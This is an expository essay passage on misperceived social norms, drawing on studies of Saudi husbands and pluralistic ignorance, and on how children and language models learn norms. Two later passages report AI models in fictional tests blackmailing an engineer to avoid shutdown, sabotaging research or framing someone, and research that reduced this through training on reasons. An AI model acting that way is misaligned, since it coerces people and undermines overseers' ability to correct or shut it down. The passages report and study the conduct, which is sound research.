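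In 2017, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area, to answer questions anonymously on their phones (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in their session would agree. The closest guess won a $20 gift card, which gave the men a reason to guess carefully.

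The researchers then showed half the men the true figure for their session. Every man could either take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men to ask what had happened since.

| | Men who did not see the true figure | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed their wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
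| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbors | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in employment. The rise in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated the others' support, which is consistent with the information working by correcting a mistake, but the study was too small to show that these men differed from the rest. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between phoning people from home and, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in malls. Telling some of the women how many young men supported women working raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

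The men might have given the answer they thought sounded modern. To check this, the researchers asked some men in a national survey how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones, so nobody had to reveal an opinion about women's work. They compared these totals with totals from a list that left out the statement about women's work, and estimated support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

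However, a man may think that women should be allowed to work and still worry about the effect on their families. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated the original questions with students at King Saud University and found much the same underestimation, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about effects on the family.

Some misperceptions may also arise because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess nearer the middle, so they underestimate widespread views and overestimate rare ones. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, which reports five experiments with 5,081 people, found this pattern for climate change. Participants underestimated how many people support climate action in general, but overestimated how many donate or engage politically.

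A pull toward the middle of the scale could account for part of the gap between 87% and 63%, but probably not all of it. The men who had not seen the true figure later guessed that only 44% of their neighbors would agree. Earlier national polling of Saudi men suggests that most neighbors did agree, and if so, this pull alone would not take the guess below 50%. It also doesn't explain the Princeton students' answers, because they placed the average student further from the middle of their scale, which was 6, than they placed themselves.

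In one sense, the norms that the students and the husbands perceived were real, since a norm in Bicchieri's sense can rest on mistaken beliefs about what others expect. A Saudi husband who thought his neighbors might look down on him for letting his wife work could have been right that there was a norm, even if he was wrong about what his neighbors thought. But anyone who concluded that women ought to stay at home because most men thought so would have started from a false premise.

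Correcting such beliefs does not always change behavior. Telling people the true level of agreement about climate change was largely ineffective in the multi-country study *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025). In *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, it somewhat changed people's stated willingness to donate, but not what they gave. Whether a correction changes behavior may depend on what was holding people back. A husband who worries about gossip has less to worry about once he learns that his neighbors agree with him, but someone who would rather keep her money still has the same reason not to donate.

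### Violations, constraints, old habits and loud minorities

A common practice can also be a violation, as on a road where nearly everyone speeds. Similarly, about 80% of the Princeton students had drunk alcohol socially that semester, although most first-year students are well below the American drinking age of 21. An observer can avoid mistaking such a practice for a requirement by watching what people do when they might get caught. Drivers who brake when they see a police car evidently know they are going too fast.

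Other patterns arise because people have little choice. Only 4% of the men in the Saudi national survey had a wife who worked outside the home, but this was poor evidence that Saudi women disapproved of such work or didn't want it. Husbands commonly had the final say, the law had required a male guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers still asked for it. Most of the wives of the men in the hotel did have jobs, usually done from home.

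A rule can also outlive the circumstances that produced it. An office that buys a dishwasher no longer needs everyone to wash their own cup, but people may keep doing it for months, and a newcomer will see the same clean cups as before. Attitudes can also change unnoticed. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation, according to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite. Language models learn from old text and can reproduce a static view while social attitudes change, according to the survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024).

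Finally, the people a learner sees may not be typical. Students at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, and the psychologist who studied them attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and faculty. Social media has a similar effect, since people with extreme views post more. Meeting more people should correct an error that comes from an unusual sample. But it may not help if everyone hides their opinion, because each new acquaintance then seems to confirm the mistake.

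Reporting bias makes text a skewed sample too, which can affect what a model does as well as what it believes. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the models were falling back on what AI systems typically do in science fiction. Training a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced such behavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show whether a model thinks that AIs *ought* to act as they do in stories.

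### Children and language models side by side

Children and language models differ in what they learn from, and researchers have looked for different mistakes in each.

| | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence they get | Actions, reactions, spoken rules and remarks about groups | Mostly text, then judgments of their answers; other agents' behavior in some simulations |
| Do they face sanctions? | Yes, such as scolding and teasing | Low rewards in training; penalties in some simulations |
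| Do they enforce norms? | Yes, often without prompting | They judge people when asked; no evidence on unprompted protest |
| See a norm where there is none | Yes, after one pointless action | No clear evidence; the main tests all had a hidden rule |
| Mistake what a norm requires | No clear evidence | Yes, by treating shared habits as compulsory |
| Mistake whom a norm covers | Yes, by applying a small group's rule to everyone | Yes, by underestimating differences between societies |
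| Endorse something because it is common | Yes, with invented groups | No evidence |

The table has blanks for models because nobody has properly tested them for two errors that researchers have shown in children, so it does not support the conclusion that models are less prone to those errors. The entries on scope are not equivalent, because the children had seen who broke the rule, whereas the models were estimating survey answers from what they had read.

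### What a fair comparison needs

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compared people and language models directly by giving both the same tool-use tasks. They argue that language models are powerful imitation engines, good at passing on what people already know but perhaps not at discovering anything new. In one task, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler goes with a compass, but only the teapot would work. Children chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, adults 95.7% and GPT-4 75.9%.

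Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concludes that children cannot innovate. They wrote 20 new problems of this kind and gave them to 100 British adults and to GPT-4o. When the model had to reply with only the name of an object, it scored 12 to 14 percentage points below the adults. When it was told to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than a point below them. A model that has to answer at once may therefore look less capable than it is. But the adults were not told to evaluate each object, so the second comparison may overstate the model's ability relative to theirs.

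The way researchers address a model also affects its answers. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six and tested whether they understood that someone can hold a false belief. The models got more answers right when playing older children. A model given a script written for preschoolers might likewise answer as a preschooler would.

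Tasks from developmental psychology still have an advantage because psychologists designed many of them to rule out other explanations. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) uses such tasks to test small models trained on the kind of language young children hear. It notes that the tasks can separate reasoning from factors such as how a child interprets the question. This approach would be especially useful for studying norms, because a model's training data, if drawn from parents' speech, would contain "we don't throw food" in roughly the proportion that a child hears it.

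The trash-bag experiment shows how hard it would be to give a model the same evidence as a child. The child sees everything in the room, including a woman pushing a snail shell with a piece of wood. A model that reads a sentence about the action also gets evidence that somebody thought it worth describing. Models that accept images avoid part of this problem, and *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) already compares such models with children on other cognitive tasks. Researchers would also need to give the model a chance to object without asking it whether anything was wrong, perhaps by letting it send messages to a second agent that handles the shell differently.

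Tests for overimitation in language models would also have to rule out mere repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models acting as agents tend to repeat an action they have just seen fail, because the action appears in their input text. Such repetition can look like overimitation without involving any belief that the action is useful or required. A model that copied a useless step should therefore also be given a version of the demonstration that mentions the step but says that nobody performed it. If the model performs the step just as often, it has not inferred anything from the demonstration.

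### Dissent, labels and reasons

The simplest way to keep a learner from mistaking a habit for a rule is to show that people differ. Schroeder and Prentice note that Solomon Asch found in 1951 that a single dissenter sharply reduces conformity. In the experiment with colored tubes, however, a dissenter changed what preschoolers thought the rule was but did not persuade them that there was no rule. Variety did not always help models either. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief despite many unpunished violations.

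Telling models outright whether something is a rule works well, as it did in *NormGym* and in the test of everyday sentences containing "must". Wording also matters to children. At the pretend tea party, one person's preference swayed them less than what "we always" do. A parent who taps a jar could therefore add, "That's just how I like to do it."

The third method is to give the reason for a rule. A newcomer who hears "wash your cup, because we only have six" can work out what to do once there is a dishwasher, but one who hears only "wash your cup" can't. Reasons also affect approval, since children thought slightly less of a custom after hearing that it began by historical accident.

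Anthropic has adopted this approach for its models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior the company wants and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company previously trained its models on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, and now wants to teach them why they should act in certain ways.

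Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic measured how training on reasons affects a model's behavior. In their tests, a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

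Training on quite different situations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, also worked. This data did as well as a set of the earlier kind 28 times its size. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

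These effects are large, but they may not come from the reasons alone. The researchers produced the reasoned examples by giving the AI extra instructions, such as to be honest or to respect established rules, and the 3% comes from the instructions that worked best. The resulting answers may have differed from the others in tone and care as well as in giving reasons. A stricter test would keep the actions and the length of each answer the same but replace the relevant reasons with irrelevant ones. The researchers also measured serious misconduct, so their results do not show whether a model trained on reasons is less likely to mistake a habit for a rule.

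Reasons can also mislead. The language-model system that took its group's triangles to be compulsory also made up a purpose for them. A learner who believes a false reason will apply a rule in the wrong places with more confidence, so it is safer to give learners the reasons than to let them guess.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles given at the time of use, instead of fixing the principles during training. The models also improved on medical and financial principles unlike those in training. A hospital could give such a model its own rules and update them when circumstances change. But the hospital would first have to write the rules down, and the model would still have to work out whether an unwritten practice all the nurses follow is a rule or a habit.
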